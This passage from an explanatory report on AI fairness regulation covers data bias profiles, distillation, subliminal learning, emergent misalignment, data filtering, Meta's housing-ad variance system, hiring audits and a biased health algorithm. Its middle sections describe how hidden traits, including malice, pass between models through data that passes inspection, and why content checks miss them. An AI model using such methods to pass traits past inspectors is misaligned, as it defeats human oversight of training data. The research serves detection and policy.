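Adding people can do harm if their labels are biased. When the researchers changed a fifth of the favourable labels, the gap was smaller in six of the eight comparisons if they left the disadvantaged group out than if they included it. Several of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so the result supports caution about labels more than it supports excluding the group. Ceccon and colleagues say nobody should use their findings to justify neglecting inclusion. They also treated the original labels as correct, so their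 tests would miss any prejudice those labels already contained.

They propose that developers publish a "data bias profile" of three numbers. One is the advantaged group's share of the data minus the disadvantaged group's share. Another is proxy capacity, measured as an AUC. The third looks for signs of biased labels by training an ordinary model on the data and calculating

separation difference = ½ [(x₁ − x₂) + (w₁ − w₂)]

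Here x₁ is the chance that the model ranks a favourable case from the advantaged group above an unfavourable case from the disadvantaged group, and x₂ is the same chance with the groups swapped. w₁ and w₂ are the AUCs for predicting the outcome within the advantaged and disadvantaged groups. If x₁ = 0.90, x₂ = 0.80, w₁ = 0.86 and w₂ = 0.82, the separation difference is (0.10 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.07. A high value means the model is worse at separating favourable from unfavourable cases when they involve the disadvantaged group, which biased labels can cause.

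The profile can help a developer choose a remedy. For marital status in the income data, it showed strong proxies and signs of label bias, and removing the strongest proxy greatly reduced the unfairness. The employment data had weak proxies, and the same step made almost no difference. But the profile has no cut-offs for acceptable values, and a developer can't use it to distinguish biased labels from real differences between groups. The separation difference also barely changed when the researchers altered labels in the reoffending data. And the developer can't calculate any of the three numbers without knowing who belongs to which group, which it may not know. The amendment that delayed the high-risk rules makes this somewhat easier because it extends the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

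The recruitment company could make its data more representative by adding 5,000 applications from people over fifty. If recruiters had unfairly rejected many of these applicants, the model would get more examples of that prejudice. Article 10 also includes duties to look for bias and to state what the data measure, which address this problem better than its requirement for representative data. Ceccon and colleagues recommend using scarce, carefully labelled data from disadvantaged groups mainly for testing models.

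### Training on another model's answers

The company could ask a larger AI model to judge the 50,000 applications, then train its own cheaper model on those judgements instead of its recruiters' decisions. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation, and it leaves a gap in all four kinds of record.

The company can document where every application came from, but its files don't include the books and websites that shaped the larger model. The applicants may be representative even though the larger model's labels reflect whatever it learned about older people. The processing history starts when the labels arrive, so it omits the training that produced them. Checking the content of the data isn't enough either, because a model can pick up a trait from data that show no sign of it, which is called subliminal learning.

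To complete its record, the company would also need the records of the larger model and of any models that helped train it. Developers rarely share that much. California's law requires a company to disclose whether it used synthetic data, but that disclosure doesn't reveal what the model generating the data had learned.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competitors in their terms of service. A developer that breaks those terms has a reason to leave the source out of its records. DeepSeek and Alibaba's cloud business helped draft the Chinese standard that requires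 developers to keep such records.

A developer can also train on another model's answers without knowing it. People post text from chatbots all over the web, and a list of scraped domains doesn't show which pages a chatbot wrote.

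## Training data that passes inspection and still changes a model

Suppose the recruitment company knows which model judged its 50,000 applications. Its staff read every judgement, find nothing objectionable, and train their own model on the file. The new model may still learn a preference that appears in none of those judgements.

Cloud, Le and colleagues first shared evidence of this effect, called subliminal learning, in July 2025. *Nature* later published the work as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

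### A teacher that loves owls

In the main experiment, the researchers turned one copy of a language model into a "teacher" with an instruction saying that it loved owls and thought about them all the time. They then showed it short lists of numbers and asked it to continue each list with up to ten more, each of at most three digits. They threw away any reply that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. Finally, they trained a fresh copy of the same model, the "student", on the remaining replies, without ever giving it the instruction about owls.

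Training on lists of numbers might itself change which animals a model names, so the researchers trained a second student on numbers from a copy of the teacher that had not been told to love owls. They asked the models 50 questions, such as one asking for their favourite animal in a single word. Gisler, He and Qiu recount in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) that students of the teacher told to love owls chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline. Traits also passed through computer code and step-by-step solutions to maths problems. In a more worrying version, the teacher was a model that earlier training had made broadly malicious. Its students picked up some of that malice from its numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations.

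*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment and extended it to actors and politicians. One student whose teacher favored Donald Trump named him in about 78 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control student. But the same model became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favored them, and Ministral, a model from another company, hardly changed.

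### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain these results. If a student and a teacher start from the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts), one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs cannot move the student away from the teacher.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, give the core of the argument in a few symbols. Let Δ be the change in weights that turned the shared starting model into the teacher. Let J be a table of how much each output on the training examples would change if each weight changed slightly. When Δ is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by

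δ = η JᵀJΔ

where η is a small positive step size and Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. To see whether the student is heading towards the teacher, take the dot product of the two changes, which is positive if they point in broadly the same direction:

Δ · δ = η |JΔ|²

The right-hand side is a square multiplied by a positive number, so it can't be negative. If it is zero, the outputs already match and the student doesn't change.

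Suppose a toy model has two weights and its output is their sum. If the teacher's weights change by (3, 1), its output shifts by 4. Training on that output with a learning rate η of 0.1 moves the student's weights by (0.4, 0.4), which brings each one closer to the teacher's and reduces the overall distance from 3.16 to 2.67, even though the output reveals only the sum.

This argument applies whatever the training examples are about, as long as the change in the teacher has some effect on its outputs for them. The examples could be numbers, recipes or judgements of job applications.

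The theorem does not guarantee that the student will acquire a particular trait, because a student can move closer to the teacher overall without doing so. If love of owls in the toy model were the first weight minus twice the second, the teacher's would have risen by 1 and the student's would have fallen by 0.4. The student's could not fall if the teacher had acquired the trait in one small training step, because Δ would then point in the direction that most increases the trait. Real teachers change by more than that, and real students take thousands of steps.

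Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied training over many steps, using a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs that stand for nothing. They trained a teacher on labelled digits, then trained a student with the same starting weights to match only the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student never saw a digit during training, but it classified 55 percent of them correctly on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, explain that both sets of outputs depend on the same earlier layers, so a student that adjusts those layers to match one set also changes the other.

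Kitkana and Arora found that the student's updates pointed very slightly towards better digit recognition on about 78 percent of steps. When they removed that component from each update, accuracy dropped to 10 percent, but the student still matched the extra outputs as well as before. This small but persistent bias therefore accounted for nearly all of the learning.

The size of the effect depends on how much of the teacher's change shows in its outputs. Zhang and Chen trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes, then trained students to match only its answers about handwritten digits. A small, simple network picked up about 41 percent of the confusion, but two networks of a type commonly used for images picked up almost none. In those networks, the two tasks were nearly separate, so a student learned little about one from training on the other.

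The theorem does not fully explain the owl result, because an instruction leaves the teacher's weights unchanged. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) largely fill this gap in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the instruction shifts the teacher's activations in a consistent direction, and that training on the numbers teaches the student to shift its own activations in nearly the same direction. Cancelling the shift in the teacher while it wrote the numbers stopped almost all of the preference from passing to the student, and cancelling it in a trained student removed more than half of the preference.

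### What a careful reader can find

Cloud and colleagues asked other language models to judge the number lists, and also put the lists into a model's prompt as examples. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that neither method revealed the trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from control lists, but its AUC was only 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. If such files pass inspection as often as clean ones, passing is not evidence that a file is clean.

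Two files of 10,000 lists can differ detectably even when the score on single lists is 0.53, because weak clues can add up over a whole file. There must be some difference, or the student would have nothing to learn from. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) looked for one by counting how often each number appeared first in a teacher's lists, then building artificial lists with those frequencies and no other pattern. In the small Pythia models, the artificial lists passed on 40 to 92 percent as much of the preference as the real ones. In the OLMo family, they passed on only 5 to 36 percent as much. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers across a larger model's replies removed most of the effect, so the signal apparently takes different forms in different models.

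Even when the signal is in the frequencies of the numbers, an inspector has to know what frequencies to expect. Language models are poor at generating random numbers, and the ones van der Weijden and colleagues tested often produced numbers like 123 and 678 whether or not they had a favourite animal. To spot an abnormal file, the inspector would need a clean file from the same model for comparison, and so would have to know which model generated it.

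Prose conveys more meaning than numbers do, so Gisler and colleagues fixed the meaning in advance. They gave the teacher, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano, 1,000 sentences to paraphrase, none of them about animals, and told it to preserve the meaning exactly. They kept only the paraphrases that a second model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for accuracy, and deleted any with words connected to the teacher's favourite animal. Students of a teacher that preferred dolphins still chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral one. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, under 3 for elephants and wolves, and not statistically significant for owls.

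They next had the teachers paraphrase sentences that insulted their favourite animals, such as a claim that dolphins are vicious bullies. The dolphin preference still rose by 18.1 points and the eagle preference by 12.8. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same insults caused no significant increase, so merely reading about dolphins doesn't explain the effect. A third model checked whether the teachers had softened the insults. After manual review, the researchers found softening in 0.3 percent of accepted dolphin sentences. But no person checked the paraphrases systematically, so some faint difference in meaning may remain.

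Such differences do explain part of a related result. In a method called phantom transfer, a teacher model with a preference, in one case for Catholicism, answers ordinary questions, and a filter removes answers that hint at the preference. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, found that about one answer in 200 still contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". When they used a newer model as the filter, it rejected about half of those answers, and student models trained on the data it kept named Catholicism about half as often.

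Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* that many kinds of data can carry a preference. They found transfer in eight tasks, seven of them new, including listing colours, first names, minerals and musical instruments, and summarising news stories. Results varied as much as in the earlier studies. When the training data were news summaries, the student picked up a preference for whales almost completely but showed no transfer of a preference for giraffes.

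### Searching for the trait without reading

If the text is uninformative, an inspector could instead look for the examples that changed the model. Data attribution methods estimate this by comparing the weight changes each example would cause with those that would produce the unwanted behaviour. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three such methods on three open models and concluded that they are unreliable. The best method worked well for a preference for dogs in one model, where the highest-ranked tenth of the individual numbers and other text fragments had as much effect as the whole file. It worked less well for a preference for elephants in the same model. When the researchers removed whole lists instead of fragments, the method had little effect in a second model and almost none in a third, except for dogs.

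A stronger signal came from "divergence tokens", the fragments of text where teachers with different preferences would have written something different. Finding them requires several other teachers for comparison. Both approaches also require knowing which trait to look for, and an inspector who already suspected that the model loved dogs could simply ask it about dogs.

Egan and colleagues developed a method that does not require naming the trait. They had one teacher write datasets for several different tasks and trained a separate copy of the same student on each. Every copy should pick up the teacher's trait to about the same extent, while the skills it learns should vary with the task. They therefore looked for a direction in which the weights change consistently across the copies, scoring each direction by roughly the average change divided by the variance.

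In a hypothetical example, three copies move by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 in the direction of a trait, and by 2, 6 and 10 in the direction of a skill. The skill has a larger average (6 versus 1) but also a much larger variance (about 10.7 versus about 0.0067). Dividing the average by the variance gives the trait a score of 150 and the skill a score of about 0.6.

On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B model, subtracting the highest-scoring direction from a student's update removed the student's preference with little or no harm to its performance on the task. Exaggerating that direction made the student mention its favourite animal in answers to unrelated questions, so an inspector could identify the trait. The method always returns some direction, even when there is no trait to find, and it requires several datasets known to come from the same teacher. The researchers tested it on only one model and only on animal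 preferences.

A student model may acquire a different trait from its teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) measured how training on one teacher's data changed the probability of 30 possible answers. Data from a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the probability of "green" by a larger factor than that of "emerald". In 75.3 percent of 900 such evaluations, another answer gained more than the teacher's preferred one. In most of those cases it belonged to the same group, such as a similar colour or a city in the same region. A developer that tests a student only for its teacher's exact preference could miss the change.

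### Related and unrelated models

Most of the strong results come from students and teachers that began as the same model. Blank and colleagues suggest this is because different models represent the same idea by different directions in their activations, and these directions have different side effects on the numbers the models generate. A student from another family therefore cannot easily pick up the teacher's preference for owls from those side effects.

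Cloud and colleagues found no clear transfer through numbers between unrelated models. Later experiments found some, but usually much less than between related models. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of small students and counted how many named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than any control student did. The last column gives the median increase among those students only, so the typical increase across all students was smaller.

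| How the student differs from the teacher | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, original training data in another order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different size | 18% | 1.9 points |
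| Different design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Feng and colleagues found a similar drop in larger models. After training on a million number lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, but a student built on Meta's Llama named them in only a few percent.

Preferences can also pass between unrelated models. In one form of distillation, the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next word. Tang and colleagues found that preferences then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, partly because the student receives the teacher's probabilities for animal names even when no animal appears in the text. Reading the text does not reveal the teacher's preference, because the student wrote the text.

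The effect also depends on how the developer trains the student. Feng and colleagues trained copies of one model on the same 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher. When training could adjust all the weights, the student named cats 3 percent of the time. When they used a low-rank adapter, a very common method that uses fewer computing resources and confines the changes to a few directions, the student named cats 87 percent of the time. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) had concluded that the effect exists only because of such adapters, but with 500,000 lists Feng and colleagues found strong transfer without one. An inspector therefore can't certify a file as safe in itself, because the same file can have little effect in one company's training run and a large effect in another's.

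### Knowing which model wrote the data

Gisler and colleagues conclude that filtering synthetic data by content is not enough, but that recording which model produced the data, and testing that model for unwanted traits, may still work. This is a good argument for provenance rules over content checks. The recruitment company can't find a bias against older applicants by reading judgements that don't express it, but it can give the model that produced those judgements applications that differ only in age and see whether its answers change. It can also check whether that model and its own were built from the same open model, which would give it more reason to worry.

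A useful record would include the instructions the model was following and any further training it had received, as well as its name. The owl-loving teacher was an ordinary model with one extra instruction, so anyone who tested the model without that instruction would have found no unusual preference for owls.

Testing the teacher also has limits. Tang and colleagues found that teachers with about equally strong preferences could pass them on to very different degrees, depending on how the documents that instilled those preferences were written. A test can also find only the traits that somebody thought to test for. Still, testing the teacher could reveal the trait to an inspector, who would have little chance of noticing it in a file of numbers.

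The usual kind of provenance record also fails to reveal a method that Feng and colleagues describe. A developer can give a student model a preference without generating any data, by selecting from an existing collection of questions, each with a better and a worse answer. The developer keeps the answer pairs for which an instruction to love owls would most increase a model's preference for the better answer. People may have written all of the text, and the record of its origin would be accurate, but only a record of how the developer chose the pairs would reveal the method.

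### Lessons that no single example contains

Subliminal learning depends on traces that mean nothing to a human reader. Training examples with a clear meaning can also change a model, because the model generalises from them further than anyone intended.

Betley, Tan and colleagues demonstrated this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a version of which later appeared in *Nature*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers coding requests with code that contains security flaws, without mentioning the flaws. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to code, such as that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, it gave malicious answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did.

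A content check could catch insecure code, but its reviewers would probably expect the damage to stay in the code. One of the controls shows why the wider effect is hard to predict. When the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the model did not show the broader malice, even though the flawed code was the same. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would slip flaws into a stranger's program, and it learned this from how the answers related to the requests.

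The two mechanisms can require opposite precautions. Feng and colleagues cite work in which a penalty for diverging from the original model kept the effects of harmful training narrow. In their own experiments on subliminal learning, similar penalties strengthened the hidden preference.

A model can also infer a fact that is not stated in its training data. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, in *Connecting the Dots* (2024), trained a model on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code number. No single example named the city or gave enough information to locate it. The trained model could still say that the city was Paris and answer other questions about it, though such inferences were unreliable, especially in smaller models. An inspector enforcing a rule to delete every document that identified the city would have found nothing to delete, because the identifying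 information was spread across many distances, as it was across many purchases in the lender's case.

### Facts that a model cannot rebuild

Removing a subject from training data does sometimes work. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out text about biological threats before training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. These models did much worse on questions about those threats and no worse on unrelated ones. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on up to 300 million words and word fragments of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this far better than models in which developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Weckbecker and colleagues count filtering among the few safeguards that have withstood such tampering.

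A biology textbook may contain only a few dangerous passages, so deleting the whole book also discards useful material. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue for filtering individual words and word fragments instead, either by hiding them from the model or by leaving them in but not training the model to predict them. Using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, they found that this removed as much unwanted ability as deleting documents did and did less damage to other abilities.

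These results are compatible with subliminal learning because detailed knowledge requires far more information than a simple preference. A model has already learned what an owl is, so training it to favour one animal out of 1,024 has to supply only ten bits, the equivalent of ten answers to yes/no questions. A table of 500 three-digit laboratory measurements contains nearly 5,000 bits. If the table wasn't in a model's training data and the model cannot calculate the values from anything else, a slight bias in that data won't supply them. Feng and colleagues found that in many of their student models, one or two directions of change in the weights accounted for nearly all of an animal preference, which fits the idea that a preference is a small adjustment to what the model has already learned.

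The argument for input rules is much stronger for this kind of knowledge, because the harm requires details that appear in documents about the subject, and a classifier can recognise most of those documents. The argument weakens as the missing details become easier to deduce. A filter that removes a conclusion but leaves all the evidence for it may achieve little, particularly as models get better at reasoning.

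Skills fall somewhere in between. Feng and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a teacher learned to count letters in a string of words, and its accuracy rose from 10 to 93 percent. Students trained on its answers to ordinary questions that didn't involve counting letters counted better than control students. The digit classifier that learned from noise is another example. Neither experiment involved dangerous knowledge, and in both the teacher and student shared a starting point. Still, a developer that carefully filters its web text and then adds answers from a closely related, unfiltered model has less reason for confidence than the filtering experiments alone would suggest.

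Filtering also controls only what the model learns in training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example after a search tool retrieved it.

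## What output tests show and what they miss

An inspector who reads training data still has to predict how the finished model will behave, whereas an output test measures that behavior. For its housing advertisements, Meta first removed inputs and later, under a court settlement, had to measure outputs.

### From targeting options to measured audiences

In 2016, ProPublica revealed that Facebook (now Meta) let advertisers stop African Americans from seeing some housing ads. In a 2019 settlement with the National Fair Housing Alliance and other groups, the company agreed to stop letting advertisers use age, sex or postcode to choose who sees ads for housing, jobs and credit. It also restricted a tool that finds users who resemble an advertiser's existing customers. The new version, Special Ad Audience, ignored demographic inputs such as age and sex.

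Facebook kept the unrestricted tool for other kinds of ads, so researchers could give both versions the same customer list and compare the results. Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) found in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"* that the restriction did little to reduce the skew. A customer list dominated by men still tended to produce an audience dominated by men.

Choosing a balanced audience doesn't ensure that a balanced group sees the ad. Each time Meta can show someone an ad, it runs an auction, and an ad's chance of winning depends partly on a model's estimate of how likely that person is to click. Suppose a landlord bids $10 per click, and the model predicts that 1.2 percent of men and 0.8 percent of women will click. Leaving aside Meta's score for the ad's quality, showing the ad is worth 12 cents for a man and 8 cents for a woman. If a rival ad is worth 10 cents for either,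 it will win the auctions for women, and only men will see the landlord's ad, even though the landlord asked Meta to reach both.

In June 2022, the Justice Department announced a settlement of its first case against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. Meta agreed to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing ads and to build a system that reduces measured differences in who sees them. The agreement defines the difference, which it calls variance, as

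variance = ½ Σ |E − D|

For each group, E is its share of all the ads that Meta recently showed to users who met the advertiser's criteria, and D is its share of this ad's showings. The sum covers all the groups. If E is 45 percent for men and D is 38 percent, the variance is ½ (7 + 7) = 7 percent. To match the two distributions, Meta would have to move 7 percent of the ad's showings from women to men.

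Meta had to keep variance low for a set share of housing ads. The table gives the targets for ads shown more than 1,000 times and the results for May to August 2024. The results come from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that checked Meta's compliance.

| Measure | Ads that had to meet it | Ads that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex, 10% or less | 91.7% | 95.1% |
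| Variance by sex, 5% or less | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Variance by estimated race, 10% or less | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Variance by estimated race, 5% or less | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta's system measures variance while an ad is running and raises or lowers the advertiser's bid for particular users. Meta (2023) says the system has no access to any individual's age, gender or estimated race. It receives totals for each group and a numerical summary of the user who might see the ad. Adjusting bids for individual users could hardly change the mix of groups unless that summary contained information about sex and race. Meta's remedy therefore seems to depend on the same kind of hidden information that made the 2019 restriction ineffective.

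### What the targets allowed

Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) checked the system independently by buying ads themselves, as they report in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads and declared one ad in each pair as housing to turn the system on. The ads were really for things like golf, hair products and colleges, because Meta may reject a housing ad that the advertiser doesn't declare. Each ad ran for a day on a budget of $20, with an audience balanced by race and sex.

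Without the system, variance by race exceeded 10 percent in all 18 pairs that measured it. With the system, it was below 10 percent in all 18 and below 5 percent in 15. Variance by sex was usually low even without the system. This comparison somewhat favors Meta, because the researchers couldn't see the correct value of E and estimated it by averaging the ads that ran with the system on. Still, very different ads reached audiences with a similar racial mix, as they should if the system works.

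In the same experiment, ads with the system on reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12 percent. The targets cover neither effect. For the hair product, which Meta would otherwise have shown more often to Black women, the researchers compared the groups in six pairs. In four of them, the system reduced the number of people reached in both groups. This is called levelling down, and it counts as a success in a test that measures only the difference between groups. Imana and colleagues also tried splitting the advertiser's budget, which reached more people in every group at lower cost, so the loss was avoidable.

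The targets also measure how often Meta shows an ad, not how many people see it. If Meta shows an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women have equal shares. Each ad also counts equally toward the targets, no matter how often Meta shows it. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the 19 percent shown most often accounted for 79 percent of all showings. If housing ads have a similar pattern, Meta could have met the 81 percent target for race while leaving most showings uncorrected. Imana and colleagues don't show that Meta did this, only that the agreement allowed it.

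Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, for which it had no legal targets. When the researchers declared the hair ad as a housing ad, about 43 to 44 percent of its showings went to Black users. When they declared it as a job or credit ad, the figure was 55 to 60 percent, close to the 60 to 65 percent they saw with the system off. The housing targets had gaps, but they apparently achieved more than the voluntary extension did. They also covered only sex and race. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) points out that the system gives no protection against discrimination based on disability, national origin or particular combinations of traits.

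Court oversight was due to last until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department. Unless the court extended it, Meta no longer has to meet the targets or let an outsider check whether it does. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to companies' policies, recorded that in September a Meta help page still listed housing among its special ad categories. But those categories are older than the variance system, so the listing isn't evidence that the system is still running.

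### Several tests of one hiring tool

Variance is one way to compare groups, and other output tests can give different results for the same system. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for jobs through a screening tool, and 600 of the men and 400 of the women could do the work. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| Measure | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Selected, out of all applicants | 49% | 36% |
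| Selected, out of those who could do the job | 75% | 75% |
| Selected, out of those who could not | 10% | 10% |
| Could do the job, out of those selected | 92% | 83% |
| Selected, when the same 2,000 résumés carry a man's or a woman's name | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| Selected, out of those with the same experience and certificates | 70% | 62% |

The simplest test divides the lower selection rate by the higher one. Here the ratio is 36/49, or 0.73. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, under the four-fifths rule.

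New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates this ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and the employer publishes a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. It also leaves employers considerable room to decide that it doesn't cover their software. Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found published audits for only 18.

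If a tool gives scores, the city's auditors count how many people in each group score above the median, but employers often interview only the top few. Suppose the scores of two equally large groups follow bell curves a quarter of a standard deviation apart. The lower-scoring group then has about 0.82 times as many people above the median as the other group, which looks acceptable, but about 0.60 times as many in the top 5 percent.

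*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) reports such ratios for about 10,000 real pairings of candidates and jobs. Software removed names and other personal details, and no model received anyone's race. For nine general-purpose language models, the lowest ratio by race ranged from 0.64 to 0.81. One of them, DeepSeek R1, scored 0.85 by sex and 0.81 by race, but only 0.62 for combinations of sex and race. It would have passed an audit that checked each trait separately. The researchers work for Eightfold, a hiring software company whose own model scored 0.96 by race, so they had a stake in the comparison. The applicants also had different qualifications, and a low ratio alone can't show whether a model inferred their race or responded to something else.

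Comparing error rates deals with differences in qualifications. The tool in the table selects 75 percent of the able applicants in both groups and 10 percent of the others, so by this test it treats men and women alike. But a woman it selects is less likely to be able to do the job than a man it selects. If q is the share of a group who could do the job, t the share of those people selected, and f the share of the others selected, then

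share of selected applicants who are able = tq / (tq + f(1 − q))

For men, this is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.04), or 92 percent. For women, it is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.06), or 83 percent. When one group has a larger share of able people than another, t, f and this result can't all match across the groups unless the tool never selects anyone who can't do the job. A regulator can't expect every measure to match, so somebody has to decide which errors matter most.

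Calculating error rates also requires information that companies often lack. An employer learns how well people work only by hiring them. Gillis notes that lenders have the same problem, because a refused applicant has no loan to repay.

Matched pairs avoid this problem. The tester submits the same application twice with one cue changed and checks whether the decision changes, without needing to know which decision was right. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 résumés for each of six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five fairly old language models to estimate salaries, each in two roles, an ordinary recruiter and a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the estimates for the male versions were 1 to 3 percent higher on average.

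Besides the name, title and pronouns, those versions differed in wording, with words like "decisive" in the male ones and "empathetic" in the female ones. In a smaller test with four models, the researchers gave both versions the same wording. A male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one acting as a senior expert. A matched pair provides strong evidence about the cue that the tester changed but very little about other cues, so the hiring tool in the table could ignore names and still infer sex from hobbies.

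### Borrowers who ought to get the same price

Gillis proposes that a regulator run a lender's finished model on hypothetical borrowers. The regulator then checks whether similar borrowers from different groups would pay the same. Ideally, the lender should not see the hypothetical borrowers beforehand, so that it can't adjust the model to suit them.

The result depends on which borrowers count as similar. Suppose minority borrowers pay 0.9 percentage points more interest on average. Among borrowers with the same income and debt, the gap might be 0.5 points, and among those who also have the same credit score, 0.2. If the regulator compares only borrowers who match on every fact the model uses, the gap is always zero, because the model gives identical inputs identical prices. Gillis stresses that this choice is moral because it determines which differences may justify a higher price. A regulator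 who compares only borrowers with the same credit score, for example, excuses any unfairness already in the scores.

The regulator's list of relevant similarities restricts the lender less than a list of approved variables would. The lender can use rent payments even if they aren't on the list. This is a problem only if it makes similar borrowers from different groups pay noticeably different prices.

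A regulator can also compare a new model with the pricing it replaces. In 2020 the US consumer finance regulator required Upstart to report how accurate its model was for each group and how it compared with other models in giving people access to credit. The comparison is a practical way to decide whether to allow a new method, but if the old prices were unfair, a slightly less unfair model will pass. Gillis therefore suggests raising the standard over time.

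### Tests need the data that input rules keep out

All these tests except matched pairs, where the tester supplies the cue, require knowing who belongs to which group. A rule that forbids a company to collect data on race therefore also prevents it from checking its results by race. Meta doesn't record users' race, so it estimates race from surnames and postcodes. Guidehouse found, using artificial data, that the measured variance depended on the confidence threshold Meta used to assign users to groups.

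Mistakes in estimating people's groups tend to hide differences between those groups. Suppose a tool selects 50 percent of one group and 35 percent of another, a ratio of 0.70. If a fifth of the people in each estimated group really belong to the other, and these mistakes are unrelated to the tool's decisions, the measured rates will be 47 and 38 percent. The measured ratio rises to 0.81, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule even though its decisions have not changed.

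The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes an exception that lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also limit access, prevent other organisations from accessing the data, and delete the data once they have corrected the bias or the permitted storage period ends. The 2026 amendment widened the exception.

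A company can reconcile the two kinds of rule by withholding data about a trait from the model but giving it to the people who test the model. This is possible under a ban on using the trait in decisions, but not under a ban on collecting it. Even where collection is legal, a company may prefer not to run the test, and the 2026 US credit rule gives it more reason not to by making evidence of intent so important.

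### A test aimed at the wrong target

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that US hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. The software gave each patient a risk score without using race as an input. The hospital in the study automatically considered patients with scores in the top 3 percent for a programme with additional nurses and appointments.

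At that cut-off, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score. The researchers calculated that if equally sick patients had received equal priority, the share of Black patients in the top group would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

The software had learned to predict the cost of a patient's care, which its developers used as a measure of need. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. Their lower costs made them look healthier than equally sick White patients.

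This software would have passed a check of its input list and also an obvious output test, comparing predicted costs with actual costs. Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost about the same, so the predictions were equally accurate for both groups. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the scores with patients' health. An output test that uses the same flawed target as the model gives false assurance, even if it covers many patients.

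The researchers worked with the manufacturer to change what the model predicted. When a new version predicted a combination of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients who had the same score, fell by 84 percent. Adding or removing inputs would not have corrected the mistake, because the model would still have been predicting the wrong thing.

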